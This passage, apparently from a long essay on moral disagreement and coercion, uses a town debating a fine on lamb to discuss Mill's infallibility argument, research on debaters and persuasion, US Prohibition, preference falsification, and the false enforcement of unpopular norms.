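Alexander illustrates the idea with a psychiatrist called Sally, whose patient believes that he is the psychiatrist and she is the patient. He is an important politician, so she can't simply commit him to hospital. She proposes that they both take a pill for delusions, and he agrees, thinking that it will cure her. The pill works and the patient recovers, though Alexander adds that half the time it cures Sally instead.

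People who argue are in a similar position, since each agrees to argue because they expect it to correct the other. Unlike the town's drug, the pill changes only the person who is mistaken.

When Alexander published a case against voting for Donald Trump in 2016, he also exposed his own side to arguments for Trump. Several Trump supporters wrote that he had moved them a little. Others argued for Trump in the comments, and two readers who had been leaning towards Hillary Clinton said they were uncomfortably close to being convinced.

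Critics have questioned how far argument favours the truth. Davis Kingsley replied to Alexander in 2019 that a method can also be asymmetric in favour of the wrong side, as Ravid reports in *Asymmetric Weapons*. A public meeting, for example, favours people with free evenings and loud voices, and a rule against losing one's temper favours people with less at stake. If members of the majority have more of these advantages, they may keep winning arguments about lamb for reasons unrelated to whether they are right.

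Alexander had second thoughts in Slate Star Codex's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*. At fifteen he thought minimum wages obviously helped the poor, and at twenty, having learned some economics, he thought they obviously hurt them. By twenty-five, studies had persuaded him to favour minimum wages again, and at thirty he was hopelessly confused. If most of the easy arguments on a question support one answer and most of the hard ones support the opposite, people who think a bit more may end up further from the truth until they have thought a great deal more.

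Alexander also worries about people who have good reasons but can't express them. Many autistic people make repetitive movements such as flapping their hands. A psychiatrist can easily argue them into admitting that it does them no good, and they then avoid the psychiatrist and carry on flapping. The teacher, who explains things for a living, might defeat a farmer who has never had to explain why he keeps sheep. She would become more confident, even though he had lost only because he was worse at arguing. Alexander does not think this excuses eating meat. Many cultures may have settled on eating meat because it is nourishing, but that has no bearing on whether it is fair to animals.

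His original claim was about ideal conditions, and his minimum standards for a productive debate are demanding. Two people with opposing views must both choose to talk, respect each other, admit that they might be the one who is wrong, have no audience cheering them on, and stick to the subject. Few political arguments come close to meeting these standards. Moral realists also face the earlier worry about whether anyone can discover moral facts, because argument doesn't tend to favour facts that nobody can detect.

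The argument from correction requires only a much weaker claim than Alexander's, namely that people who are wrong are more likely to come across and take in evidence and reasons against their view if they argue than if they don't. Experiments can partly answer whether this is true.

### Experiments on people who argue

One reason to doubt that arguing exposes people to correction is that they may talk themselves into the case they prepare. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, tested this at international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign experienced debaters to a side. Because the assignment is random, a difference in belief between the two sides is evidence that having to argue for a position changes what people believe.

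Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries, who argued over 19 motions at four tournaments. One motion was that the house regrets the EU's introduction of freedom of movement. The debaters filled in one survey after fifteen minutes of preparation and another after debating for about an hour. They estimated how likely it was that factual statements relevant to the motion were true, and that teams defending the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms. They could win money for accurate answers to both. They also divided up to ten euros between a neutral charity and one that campaigned on the issue. The table gives the average gap between debaters who had to defend the motion and those who had to oppose it.

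| What the debaters reported | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that help the motion | 7.2 percentage points | 5.1 percentage points |
| Confidence that its defenders would win elsewhere (online tournaments) | 6.9 percentage points | 7.9 percentage points |
| Donations to the motion's side, on a nine-step scale | 0.1 of a step | 0.2 of a step |

Fifteen minutes of preparation was enough to shift what people believed, even about checkable facts. Of the two gaps in donations, only the second was large enough to distinguish from chance. Hearing the other side for an hour did not reliably close any of the gaps. The debaters had been listening, since at the online tournaments they could list an average of 3.5 arguments for the opposing side afterwards, up from 2.8 before. At the end of the tournament, the shift in factual beliefs was still about four-fifths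 as large as it had been straight after the debates. Raising the prize for accuracy from five euros to fifty made no clear difference.

More encouragingly, the debates seem to have weakened the biases that people brought with them, though not the ones they acquired by being told to win. Because sides were assigned at random, debaters often had to argue against their own political leanings. Before the debate, those whose politics matched the motion were 4.6 points more inclined to believe the facts that helped it. Afterwards the difference was 1.4 points.

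None of this evidence is quite about moral views. The donations come closest, and the effect on them was weak. Some of the laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues review did ask about fairness. In 1993, Loewenstein and colleagues had 160 people negotiate over a fictitious trial, and those who argued for one side put a fair settlement about $17,700 higher than those who argued for the other did. Laboratory effects are generally larger, with those at the tournaments only about a fifth of the laboratory average. Laboratory effects may also shrink when other researchers repeat the work. When Hippel and Hoeppner replicated a similar experiment in 2019, they found a still considerable effect, about half as large as the original.

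Part of the explanation is that debaters spend their preparation time on arguments for their own side and then fail to allow for this. They may also benefit from believing what they say. *Persuasion and self persuasion* (Imperfect Cognitions, 2020), by two of the same economists, describes an experiment in which people became more confident of their own performance on an intellectual test when they learned that they could earn money by persuading others. The more confident they were, the more persuasive they became. The teacher may well be a little surer of her case when she sets out for the farm than she was before she rehearsed it.

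Unlike debaters, who try to beat their opponents, many persuaders have to win theirs over. Kalla and Broockman (2022), in *Voter Outreach Campaigns Can Reduce Affective Polarization among Implementing Political Activists*, studied activists in three American campaigns, two about immigration and one about the 2020 presidential election. The campaigns trained them to hold long, two-way conversations with voters who disagreed with them. Kalla and Broockman measured how the activists felt about supporters of the other party before and after this work. Their dislike fell enough to reverse more than a decade of growing hostility between the parties. The activists' comments suggested that this was because they had heard how things looked from the other side and had begun to see its supporters as individuals.

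Mark Pack notes in *Canvassing*, a British blog post on the research, that this is one study from one country. The study also measured feelings about people, and an activist may warm to voters without changing her mind about immigration. She may be more willing to listen to an objection from someone she does not despise, but a separate study would have to test that.

Contact alone seems to do less. *Elections Reduce Activists' Animus*, which followed party activists over time, found that meeting their opponents on election day did not make them less hostile. Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired strangers from opposing parties for video calls on randomly assigned topics. People who described their perfect day to each other felt much less dislike afterward, but the effect faded, and conversations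 about why they supported their own parties had no such effect. The campaigners, however, became friendlier even though they had talked about disagreements. Their training in how to listen may explain the difference, but these studies were not designed to test that.

The best evidence that arguments can correct confident people comes from puzzles. In a typical one, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people answer that there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried, and if she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

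In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier (2014) gave people problems with one right answer and then showed them an argument against their answer. Many who had been wrong switched to the right answer, and hardly anyone who had been right switched to a wrong one. The most confident were as likely to change their minds as the least confident. When people worked in groups, a member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even if someone else was more confident. Many of those persuaded had not merely given in, because they could then solve new problems of the same type by themselves.

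Moral questions differ from the puzzle about Linda because people's livelihoods can depend on the answer, and because few moral claims have a proof that everyone accepts once they have seen it. But parts of moral arguments do resemble puzzles. The teacher's three beliefs about the deer are inconsistent, and she can see this as clearly as anyone can see the answer about Linda. It is harder to show her which belief to give up.

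Mercier and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber have a theory that would explain both the debaters and the puzzle-solvers. They think human reasoning evolved for arguing with others, and that people are biased and lazy when they produce arguments but fairly good at judging the arguments others give them. If so, the teacher won't learn much by making her case, and may even become more stubborn. She is more likely to learn when the farmer answers.

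### When persuaders are more likely to learn

Persuasion allows the persuader to be corrected but does not ensure it. Looking at the evidence before she takes a side makes correction more likely. In the experiment that Hippel and Hoeppner repeated, some pairs of negotiators learned which party they would represent before reading the case papers, and others learned it afterwards. The pairs who knew their sides while reading disagreed much more about what settlement would be fair. The teacher has already picked her side, but the council could ask undecided residents to hear both cases.

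Experience helps a little. The more experienced half of the debaters shifted their factual beliefs less than half as much as the others, but they were just as prone to overrate the strength of their assigned side. Having an aim other than winning probably helps more, as the debaters' political differences suggest.

According to research McKenna reviews, people also think harder about an issue when it matters to them, when they have time, when they are already ambivalent, and when they expect to have to justify themselves. The last condition favors public debate, but Alexander wanted no audience because crowds reward quick, biting answers. The town would do well to hold both private conversations and public meetings, and to be patient with both. Alexander says he has never changed his mind about anything in a single moment.

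He also describes a case in which people who disagreed corrected a mistake together. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had reported that correcting people's misconceptions could strengthen them. Two other researchers, Porter and Wood, tried to reproduce the result and found the opposite. The four then designed a larger study together instead of attacking each other in print, and checked the results independently. They found that corrections mostly did not backfire, and Nyhan and Reifler helped publicise the finding even though it went against their earlier work.

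The teacher and the farmer could do something similar to find out how his lambs die. They could agree beforehand on what would count as suffering, visit the abattoir together, and publish only what they both accepted, though they would still have to argue about the deer.

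## Silencing opinion and compelling conduct: Mill and his critics

The town could start fining people for buying lamb, hold a public meeting about the fine the next day, and drop it within the week if enough people changed their minds. The fine compels conduct without silencing anybody, so step 4 of the argument, that compulsion closes off the ways of correcting mistakes, seems to be false of this town.

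The objection is awkward for anyone who takes the argument from John Stuart Mill, because he accepted much of it. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill allows governments to compel many kinds of conduct but denies them any right to silence an opinion.

### Why silencing assumes infallibility

Mill thinks a government has no right to silence opinion, even with the people's approval. All of mankind has no more right to silence one dissenter than the dissenter would have to silence mankind. He argues that silencing a view mainly harms the people who reject it. If the view is true, they lose the chance to correct their mistake, and if it is false, they lose the better understanding of their own view that comes from having to defend it.

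When the silenced view may be true, he says that silencing it "is an assumption of infallibility". The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People who suppress a view because it is false are relying on their own judgement that it is false.
2. Like any human judgement, this one may be mistaken.
3. By suppressing the view, they settle the question for everyone else and stop anyone from showing them the mistake.
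4. Only people who could not be mistaken would be entitled to do that.
5. So they are treating themselves as infallible, whatever they say about themselves.

For Mill, people assume infallibility when they decide a question for others without letting them hear the other side. He says he would condemn this just as much if people did it on behalf of his own most solemn convictions. Someone can be completely sure that God exists, or that eating meat is wrong, without assuming infallibility in this sense.

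Mill observes that almost everyone admits to being fallible, but few people take precautions against it. They trust what "the world" thinks, by which they mean their own party, church or class. It doesn't trouble them that the same causes that made someone an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist in Peking. Mill's historical cases make the same point. He believes that the court that condemned Socrates for impiety and corrupting the young honestly found him guilty, and that the people who had Jesus put to death as a blasphemer were, if anything, better than average. These cases are good evidence that sincere and respectable people can suppress something valuable, but they don't show how often this happens, because most of the people who were silenced for worthless ideas have been forgotten.

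### Bad taxes and unjust wars

Mill then raises an objection to his own argument. Governments have levied bad taxes and fought unjust wars, yet nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight. People who refused to act on any opinion that might be wrong would neglect all their duties. On this view, a government that suppresses a doctrine it honestly thinks dangerous is acting on its best judgement, as it does when it sets a tax, and it need not claim to be infallible to do either.

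Mill answers that presuming an opinion is true because nobody has refuted it, though everybody was free to try, is very different from assuming it is true to prevent people from refuting it. Freedom to contradict an opinion is what "justifies us in assuming its truth for purposes of action". He points out that even the Catholic Church, which he considers the most intolerant of churches, listens to a devil's advocate before declaring anyone a saint.

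This answer defends free speech by explaining when people may act on their beliefs, and some of those actions involve compelling others. A majority that has listened to every objection and still thinks a tax is fair may collect it from those who disagree. By the same reasoning, the town may fine people for buying lamb, provided it holds the meeting on Tuesday and lets the farmer say what he likes. The infallibility argument supports his right to contradict the majority, but not a right to disobey it.

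The fine can still make it harder for the majority to correct its own mistakes. Mill thinks people correct their mistakes through discussion and experience, and that they need both, because few facts "tell their own story" without explanation. A ban on conduct lets the discussion continue but removes some of the experience. If lamb had been illegal for ten years, the town would be discussing it largely from memory. This is one reason Mill extended his defence of free opinion to what he called experiments in living.

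### Why the liberty principle needs its own grounds

The best-known idea in *On Liberty* is the liberty principle, according to which society may use force or social pressure against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, and never merely for the adult's own good. The infallibility argument cannot establish this principle, because a council could break it without silencing anyone. For example, it could make every resident take cod liver oil for their health and let them complain about it in the local paper.

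Turner (2020), in *The Arguments of On Liberty*, explains that Mill's defence of free discussion and his liberty principle rest on different grounds. Turner points out that Mill admits free discussion often worsens hostility between sects but argues that its benefits outweigh this harm, so his defence does not depend on speech being harmless. Turner calls these grounds educative, because the main benefit is that discussion and a variety of ways of living improve the people exposed to them. The liberty principle rests on organisational grounds, which concern who is most competent to decide a question. Even the most ordinary person knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else does, so decisions that affect only them should be theirs. Mill used similar reasoning to argue that town councils should handle purely local business, and that one civilised country should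 not interfere in the internal affairs of another.

The difference matters because one of these grounds could fail while the other holds. Turner thinks that if psychologists showed that people are often poor judges of their own interests, Mill could give up his absolute ban on paternalism and keep his whole case for free discussion. The two grounds also limit a democratic majority differently. A majority that takes back decisions it has left to individuals may be acting foolishly, but it is within its rights. It has no right to undermine free discussion and social experiment, because without them it could not reasonably expect to improve. Turner suggests that this is one way of stating the point of the infallibility argument.

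The liberty principle may not help the town's meat-eaters much. If lambs count among the "others" whom meat-eaters harm, the council has jurisdiction, but that only entitles it to consider whether a fine would do more good than harm. Turner quotes Mill's view that the burden of proof always falls on those who want a prohibition. The council ought to count the loss of experience as a harm, along with the harm to the butcher's livelihood.

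Mill kept to the liberty principle even when he disliked the result. The philosopher C. L. Ten recounts, in a chapter republished by The Victorian Web, that Mill considered Mormon polygamy a step backwards for civilisation but denied that outsiders had any right to force Mormons to give it up, because everyone directly concerned seemed content. Mill thought a wise person may point out the way to others, but that the power to compel them into it is "corrupting to the strong man himself". That remark is closer to the argument from correction than the liberty principle is, because it concerns what compulsion does to the enforcer.

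### Stephen's reply and Mill's defenders

James Fitzjames Stephen was an English lawyer who had spent two and a half years in the government of India. According to Liberty Fund's *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* (1993), he admired *On Liberty* when it came out but later attacked it in a series of newspaper articles, which he published as the book *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* in March 1873. Mill died two months later, so the replies to Stephen have come from others.

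Stephen denies that people who suppress a view must think themselves infallible. First, they can be rationally sure of something whether or not others are free to contradict it. He says there are plenty of reasons not to forbid people to deny that London Bridge exists, but the fear of weakening the proof that it does is not one of them. Second, a government may suppress a view without judging it false. Using Mill's own example, Stephen argues that Pontius Pilate's duty was to keep the peace in Palestine, to judge as well as he could what this required, and to act accordingly. On this view, Pilate did not need an opinion on whether Jesus was the son of God.

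Stephen is right about the bridge, but the example does not help him much. A defender of Mill can reply that people are so sure London Bridge exists partly because millions of others would have said so if it were gone. Even without them, anyone who doubted it could go and look. Nobody can settle whether eating meat is wrong by looking, so people who judge that question depend far more on hearing objections to their view.

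Mill had anticipated the argument about Pilate. He says that people who suppress a doctrine as harmful still assume they are infallible, now about its harm rather than its truth, because its harmfulness is also a matter of opinion. Pilate might have been wrong about the danger of a riot, or about whether an execution would prevent one. The truth of a doctrine also affects whether it does good, so people who are forbidden to argue that it is true cannot properly argue that it is harmless.

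Here Mill gives the best reason for treating opinion and conduct differently. If the town bans lamb, anyone can still argue that eating lamb is right and the ban is a mistake. If it bans the *opinion* that eating lamb is right, the opinion's defenders can no longer make their most important argument against banning it, which is that it is true. A law against an opinion therefore makes it harder to discover that the law is a mistake, which a law against conduct need not do.

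Stephen could still insist that a governor facing a mob has to do something, and Mill would partly agree. In a later chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill says that a newspaper may print the claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the authorities may punish a man who shouts it to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house. The man may publish the same opinion the next day, so punishing him deprives the town of very little that could correct its mistakes.

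Later defenders have disagreed about how much of the infallibility claim to keep. Brown (2010), in *On behalf of J. S. Mill's 'Assumption of Infallibility' Argument*, keeps all of it. On his reading, as the blogger thiagovscoelho (2022) summarises it, officials can assume infallibility by being sure that they have a moral right to suppress something, even if they do not think it false. Brown applies this to the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's case of a government that stops an inventor who hates mankind from broadcasting a household recipe for nerve gas on television. The government stops him because it believes the recipe works. But most people would want it to stop the broadcast, so if it is assuming infallibility, assuming infallibility is sometimes right, and the charge becomes a much weaker objection to suppression. Turner reads Mill more narrowly, taking "discussion" to mean the sincere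 expression of moral and political opinions, which does not include a recipe for nerve gas.

Haworth (2007), in *On Mill, Infallibility, and Freedom of Expression*, concedes that Mill's claim about infallibility faces many objections, but thinks its anti-authoritarian core survives them. This seems the better approach. The argument from correction needs only the observation that people who silence their critics keep relying on a judgement after removing the best means of finding out that it is wrong. It can do without the word "infallible", which invites the reply that nobody really thinks he is infallible.

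Stephen also believed that for every person whom the criminal law restrains from one act, fear of what the neighbours will think restrains many people from innumerable acts. Liberty Fund explains that he welcomed this, because he regarded such disapproval as the essence of morality and thought that liberty depended on it. If he was right about its strength, the farmer might be legally free to speak at Tuesday's meeting and still stay at home. Stephen had no simple rule for when pressure goes too far, and preferred to weigh its advantages and disadvantages case by case. But he thought that regulating friendship or family life by law or public opinion was like removing an eyelash from someone's eye with tongs.

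### The view that all coercion impairs correction

The physicist David Deutsch, who thinks wrong values tend to go with false factual theories, founded the Taking Children Seriously movement with Sarah Fitz-Claridge. Utne Reader's *Taking Children Seriously* reports that its members believe parents can and should raise children without ever making them do things against their will. Deutsch and Fitz-Claridge object to coercion itself, whether or not it silences anyone.

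Deutsch (1997), in *Taking Children Seriously and fallibilism*, contrasts two kinds of rules for living with other people. The first kind deals with what to do when one's own ideas may be mistaken and other people's opposing ideas may be true. The second kind deals with how to become certain and how to behave afterwards, and he calls these rules "a recipe for tyranny". Mill had used Newton's laws as his example of a belief that had earned its authority by surviving criticism. Deutsch lists them among the ideas that people once thought unquestionable and that turned out to be severe errors.

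In *What do you have against coercion?*, Fitz-Claridge argues that coercion decides between rival ideas by which side is stronger, regardless of their content. Scott Alexander makes the same complaint about symmetric weapons. Fitz-Claridge adds that coercion makes part of a person's mind get stuck, so that the person can no longer correct errors there. According to the Taking Children Seriously website, children whose parents force them to stop doing something may stop caring about it, because this hurts less than continuing to want it.

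If this is right, the meeting doesn't justify the fine. However good the discussion is, on Wednesday the butcher must act on an argument that did not convince him. Fitz-Claridge quotes the philosopher William Godwin, who wrote in 1793 that a man who claims a strong argument as his reason for punishing "really punishes me because his argument is weak". But using force doesn't show that an argument is weak. A householder may have an excellent argument against burglary and still call the police because the burglar is not willing to discuss it.

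Deutsch (1996), in *What sort of conflict is coercion?*, discusses a definition that clarifies the theory: someone is coerced when another person forces them to act on one idea while a rival idea is still active in their mind. The same speed limit would then coerce a driver who thinks it is silly but not one who thinks it is sensible, and the theory predicts damage only to the first driver's thinking.

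Ordinary laws test the theory in different ways. A law that everyone must drive on the right overrules a visitor who prefers the left, but neither choice is a mistake, so there is almost nothing to correct. A speed limit of thirty miles an hour might well be a mistake, and while drivers obey it nobody will learn what happens on that road at forty. But the council can learn something from similar roads elsewhere and from drivers who ignore the limit. The law against assault damages the theory most, because it coerces the man who would like to hit the farmer for speaking at the meeting, and without it the farmer might not speak. Coercing one person can therefore help everyone else keep learning.

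In a democracy the stronger side is the one with more votes, and arguments can change votes, so a law is also not quite a contest of strength. The butcher must pay the fine whatever his reasons, but voters can consider those reasons when they decide whether to keep it.

Deutsch himself leaves room for some of this. In a 2001 email, reproduced on the website Critical Rationalism, he replies to a grandfather whose granddaughters draw on the walls of a rented house and who forbids them to jump on his furniture. Deutsch says that when people hate each other or cannot reason together, the owner's wishes usually decide the matter. Among people who like each other and want to do right, he treats each person's preference as a guess about the right use of the furniture, which discussion may change. He cites Popper's view that it matters less who rules than how people can remove bad rulers and reverse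 bad policies. By that standard, a fine that the town can repeal next month is much better than one it cannot repeal.

The Taking Children Seriously movement makes an exception for emergencies too, and advises saving people's lives when there is no time to ask whether they want to be saved. It also warns that unwanted criticism can cripple someone's thinking, so the teacher might do some harm even by arguing with the farmer, if she follows him round his field to do it.

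Deutsch says that no experiment could refute the theory of Taking Children Seriously, including its claim that coercion freezes part of the mind, and he supports the theory by argument alone. But some parts of it ought to be testable, such as the claim that people stop caring about what others force them to give up. If this happened often, a ban could wear down opposition to itself even while everybody remained free to speak. This does not seem to have happened under the best-known national ban on a common pleasure.

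### Prohibition in the United States

The Eighteenth Amendment to the American constitution took effect in January 1920 and banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks. Drinking stayed legal, and people could finish what they already had at home. Supporters wanted to protect drinkers from themselves and wives and children from drunken husbands, so only some of their reasons conflicted with the liberty principle. Writing about earlier bans in American states, Mill argued that a law against selling drink is really a law against using it. He noted that several states, including Maine, which had started the movement, had repealed their laws because they could not enforce them.

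National Prohibition, which lasted almost fourteen years, compelled conduct but left speech free, so it is a good test of what free speech can do.

Opponents of Prohibition published, lobbied and held rallies throughout the ban. Their most useful recruits had once supported it. Pauline Sabin, a prominent Republican, had at first welcomed the ban because she thought it would help her two sons. In 1929 she founded a women's organisation to campaign for repeal, which eventually claimed more than a million members and made it hard for Prohibition's supporters to keep claiming that they spoke for American mothers. In 1932 John D. Rockefeller Jr., who never drank and had given money to the Anti-Saloon League, announced that he too now supported repeal. He wrote that drinking had increased, that illegal speakeasies had replaced saloons, and that respect for the law had declined.

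Votes took longer to have an effect. In the 1928 presidential election, Herbert Hoover, who supported Prohibition, easily beat Al Smith, who wanted to relax it, and the next year Congress raised the maximum penalties. The election is poor evidence of what Americans thought about drink, because they were also voting on the economy and on whether a Catholic should be president. The campaigners of 1919 had made repeal difficult by putting the ban in the Constitution. Ending it required two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so thirteen states could have kept it in force for the other thirty-five. Senator Morris Sheppard, who had helped to write the amendment, said in 1930 that repeal had virtually no chance.

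Repeal took three years. The Democrats promised it in 1932 and won, and Congress sent the question to specially elected state conventions instead of state legislatures. This gave voters something close to a referendum on alcohol alone. Utah became the thirty-sixth state to approve repeal on 5 December 1933.

Juries in some cities often refused to convict. An acquittal protected the defendant, and prosecutors could learn from it that they were wasting their time, but jurors do not give reasons. They might have opposed the law, disbelieved a policeman or been customers of the accused. Many cases never reached a jury, because the courts were so crowded that prosecutors offered light fines in return for guilty pleas. Some state governments made their position clearer. New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923, leaving the work to federal agents, and its legislators had to defend that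 decision in public.

Disobedience probably did more than juries to change minds, because supporters of the ban could see it for themselves. But an opponent could look at a speakeasy and conclude that the law was hopeless, while a supporter could conclude that the police needed more money. Mill remarked that facts need discussion to bring out their meaning, and here it took ten years of discussion for the opponents' interpretation to prevail.

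People could also misjudge the ban's effects from what they saw. Rockefeller was probably wrong to think that drinking had increased. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that consumption fell at first to about 30 per cent of its earlier level, then rose to between 60 and 70 per cent. They had to infer this from data such as cirrhosis deaths and arrests for drunkenness, because illegal sales went unrecorded. Before the ban, anyone could have looked up how much alcohol the government had taxed. The ban ended most of the legal trade that produced those figures, which people now needed to judge whether it was working.

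The ban also hid moderate drinkers, who would have been its best critics. Americans could read about gangsters every morning, but they could no longer see people in their own country have two beers in an orderly bar and go home. They could still find examples abroad, and opponents of the ban often pointed to Quebec, where a government commission sold wine and spirits legally from 1921.

Historians can reasonably disagree about how far the repeal of Prohibition corrected a mistake. By 1932 the country was in a depression, and the government wanted taxes and voters wanted jobs from a legal drinks trade. Neither motive is evidence that Prohibition had been wrong from the start. Most of those who changed their minds for moral reasons did so about compulsion. Rockefeller still thought people should not drink, but no longer thought the government should try to stop everyone from drinking.

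Free speech and elections survived Prohibition because Congress left them alone. Juries and speakeasies also helped correct the ban, but only because people were able to break the law. If nobody had been able to pour an illegal drink, the country would still have had newspapers and elections, but journalists would have had much less to report about the ban and voters much less to judge it by.

### What compulsion leaves open and what it removes

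When speech is free, a law that compels conduct leaves these routes of correction open:

- People can argue against the law, and can say that the conduct it forbids is right.
- Voters can repeal it, although lawmakers can make this slow by requiring more than a simple majority.
- Jurors, police officers and local governments can decline to enforce it, as long as they have some discretion.
- People who break the law, and people who live where it does not apply, can provide some evidence of what it prevents.

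The same law still removes or weakens several things:

- The enforcer has less reason to listen.
- Nobody can practise the forbidden conduct openly, and those who practise it secretly may not be typical.
- Ordinary records, such as sales figures and tax returns, disappear along with the legal trade.
- People who made their living from the conduct lose the money they might have spent on defending it.
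- If the law is a mistake, everyone has to live with it for as long as it takes to win the argument and then the vote.

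## What an enforcer stops learning when people are made to comply

Suppose that for ten years the town has fined people for buying lamb, and a councillor asks residents at their doors whether they support the fine. Nearly all of them say yes. Some mean it, but others say so because they remember that the butcher had to close or assume that all their neighbours approve, and the councillor can't tell which answers are sincere. The council has given people a reason to keep some opinions to themselves, even though it hasn't banned any.

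### Why unpopular rules can look popular

Preference falsification occurs when social or legal pressure leads people to publicly express views they do not hold. The economist Timur Kuran (1989) used the idea in *Sparks and prairie fires* to explain why some revolutions surprise everyone involved.

The Shah of Iran had a secret police force, and foreign intelligence services were also watching his country. In September 1977 the CIA concluded that his position was very secure, and sixteen months later he went into exile. The revolution also surprised the people who made it. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who led it from abroad, was predicting victory in public but told close associates that the Shah would survive the unrest. Lenin likewise predicted, in a talk in Switzerland at the start of 1917, that people his age would not live to see revolution in Russia. The Tsar fell within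 weeks. Two days before his fall, his wife blamed the general strike in the capital on hooligans who, she thought, would probably have stayed at home if the weather had been very cold.

In Kuran's model, people decide what to say in public by weighing their reputation against their integrity. Each side rewards its supporters, and a bigger side can reward them more. But people dislike saying what they do not believe, especially when it is far from their real view. If *x* is a person's private preference and *y* is the one she expresses, she chooses the *y* that maximizes R(*y*) + N(*y* | *x*), where R is what she gains in reputation and N is the satisfaction of being honest. She ignores the benefits of a change of government because her voice makes almost no difference to whether it happens.

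As open opposition grows, speaking out therefore becomes worthwhile for people who dislike the government less and less. Each person has a threshold, which is the share of the population that must already oppose the government openly before she will do so too. Kuran illustrates this with a society of ten people, whose thresholds in per cent are:

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The first person opposes the government whatever anyone else does, so open opposition stands at 10 per cent. It stays there because the next two people will join only when it reaches 20. Now suppose that the second person has an unpleasant encounter with an official and her threshold falls from 20 to 10. She joins the first, and opposition reaches 20 per cent. That is enough for the third person, who takes it to 30, which is enough for the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten people oppose the government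 and only the last, whose threshold is 100, does not.

If the third person's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, the same encounter would have raised opposition only from 10 to 20 per cent. Both societies start with one open opponent in ten, so a ruler who listens only to what people say in public can't tell which he governs. His opponents can't tell either, which is how Khomeini could be as wrong as the Shah. *Now out of Never*, an article about the 1989 collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe, applies the same theory and concludes that people who hid their dislike of those governments misled everyone, "including themselves".

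The jump from 10 to 90 per cent does not show that nine people had objected all along. Someone with a threshold of 80 may detest the government but have four children to feed, or may hardly mind it at all. Kuran points out that many of the Shah's supporters went over to Khomeini as his chances improved, while those who privately liked the Shah best held out longest. Some people support whichever side seems likely to win. Kuran also suggests that revolutionary governments often turn to repression, even against people who risked their lives for the revolution, because their leaders remember how quickly the last government's support crumbled. Repression then leaves them knowing as little about what people think as the last government did.

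Governments can also fall unexpectedly because soldiers refuse to shoot or a war goes badly, and nobody has a reliable record of what Iranians privately thought in 1977. The theory is more convincing when researchers can compare what people say in public with what they say when nobody can hold it against them.

### People who enforce rules they do not believe in

Residents who report neighbours for smuggling in lamb chops, without being asked to, may not support the ban. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) argue in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* that some people enforce a rule because they do not believe in it. Someone who goes along only to fit in may worry that others can see through her, and criticising an offender makes her look sincere. A councillor who distrusts polite answers could therefore mistake these reports for stronger evidence of support.

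Willer and colleagues tested this at a wine tasting with 52 students. They gave each student three cups of non-alcoholic wine, two from the same bottle and a third of the same wine with vinegar added. The students believed they were sharing grades by computer with five other tasters, all of whom the researchers had invented. Four of these tasters graded first. They praised the first cup and graded the other cup of the identical wine below even the one with vinegar. The student graded next. Then the last invented taster, unlike the other four, gave the two identical wines the same grade.

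Of the 51 students whose results survived a computer crash, 27 agreed with the group that the second cup was worse than the first, and three of those also put it below the vinegar. All the students then graded the other tasters' ability, half of them anonymously and half believing that everyone would see their grades. Among students who had gone along with the group, those who graded anonymously rated the dissenter above the four who had agreed with one another, while those who expected their grades to be seen rated the dissenter below the four. Students who had not gone along with the group favoured the dissenter either way.

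Willer and colleagues inferred what the students really thought from their anonymous grades. They did not ask directly, because people who have just stated a belief feel pressure to act consistently with it. The grades are a reasonable but imperfect sign. Eleven students preferred the second cup to the first, though the two were identical and nobody had encouraged them to, so people evidently taste differences that don't exist. Some of the 27 may therefore have honestly preferred the first cup. Such preferences would not explain why those who graded in public were harder on the dissenter, since the researchers had picked them at random.

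A second experiment, in which students evaluated an academic text, had a similar result. In a third, observers took people who enforced a norm to be genuine supporters of it. Together, these results suggest that an enforcer will find it harder to learn what people think. According to Kim and Zuckerman Sivan's *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, people who enforce a rule seem more sincere than bystanders even though they are more likely to have broken it in private.

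False enforcement also makes an unpopular rule last longer. If people merely keep quiet because each thinks the others approve, the rule may collapse as soon as they find out the truth, as when a child laughs at the emperor in Hans Christian Andersen's story. The child would find it harder to laugh if the courtiers turned on anyone who did. In earlier computer simulations, Willer, Macy and the sociologist Damon Centola found that a very small number of true believers could cause conformity and false enforcement to spread through a whole population without converting anybody.

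A wine tasting is very different from a moral dispute. The students had known of the other tasters, who were fictitious, for a few minutes, and they risked only looking unsophisticated. People who fear a fine or the loss of a job have more reason to pretend. But they also hold their moral views more firmly than most students hold their views on wine, so they may be less willing to pretend.

### What people say when nobody can identify them

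Researchers can estimate how many people hold a risky opinion without asking anyone to admit to it. In a list experiment, they give half of the respondents three harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which. The other half get the same three statements plus a sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.2, researchers would estimate that about 70 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement, without knowing which people do.

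In June and November 2020, political scientists used this method in two online surveys in China, each with about 2,000 respondents. They also asked people directly about the same statements. The direct answers below are from June, and the November answers were almost the same.

| Statement | Agreed when asked directly | Estimate from the list experiments |
|---|---|---|
| I support Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65–70% |
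| The government works for the people | 91% | About 65% |
| China's system of government is best | 86% | Just over 50% |

When the researchers asked directly, only 8 per cent of the respondents who would not join a protest said that they feared the consequences. In the list experiments, the estimated share of people held back by fear was nearly 40 per cent.

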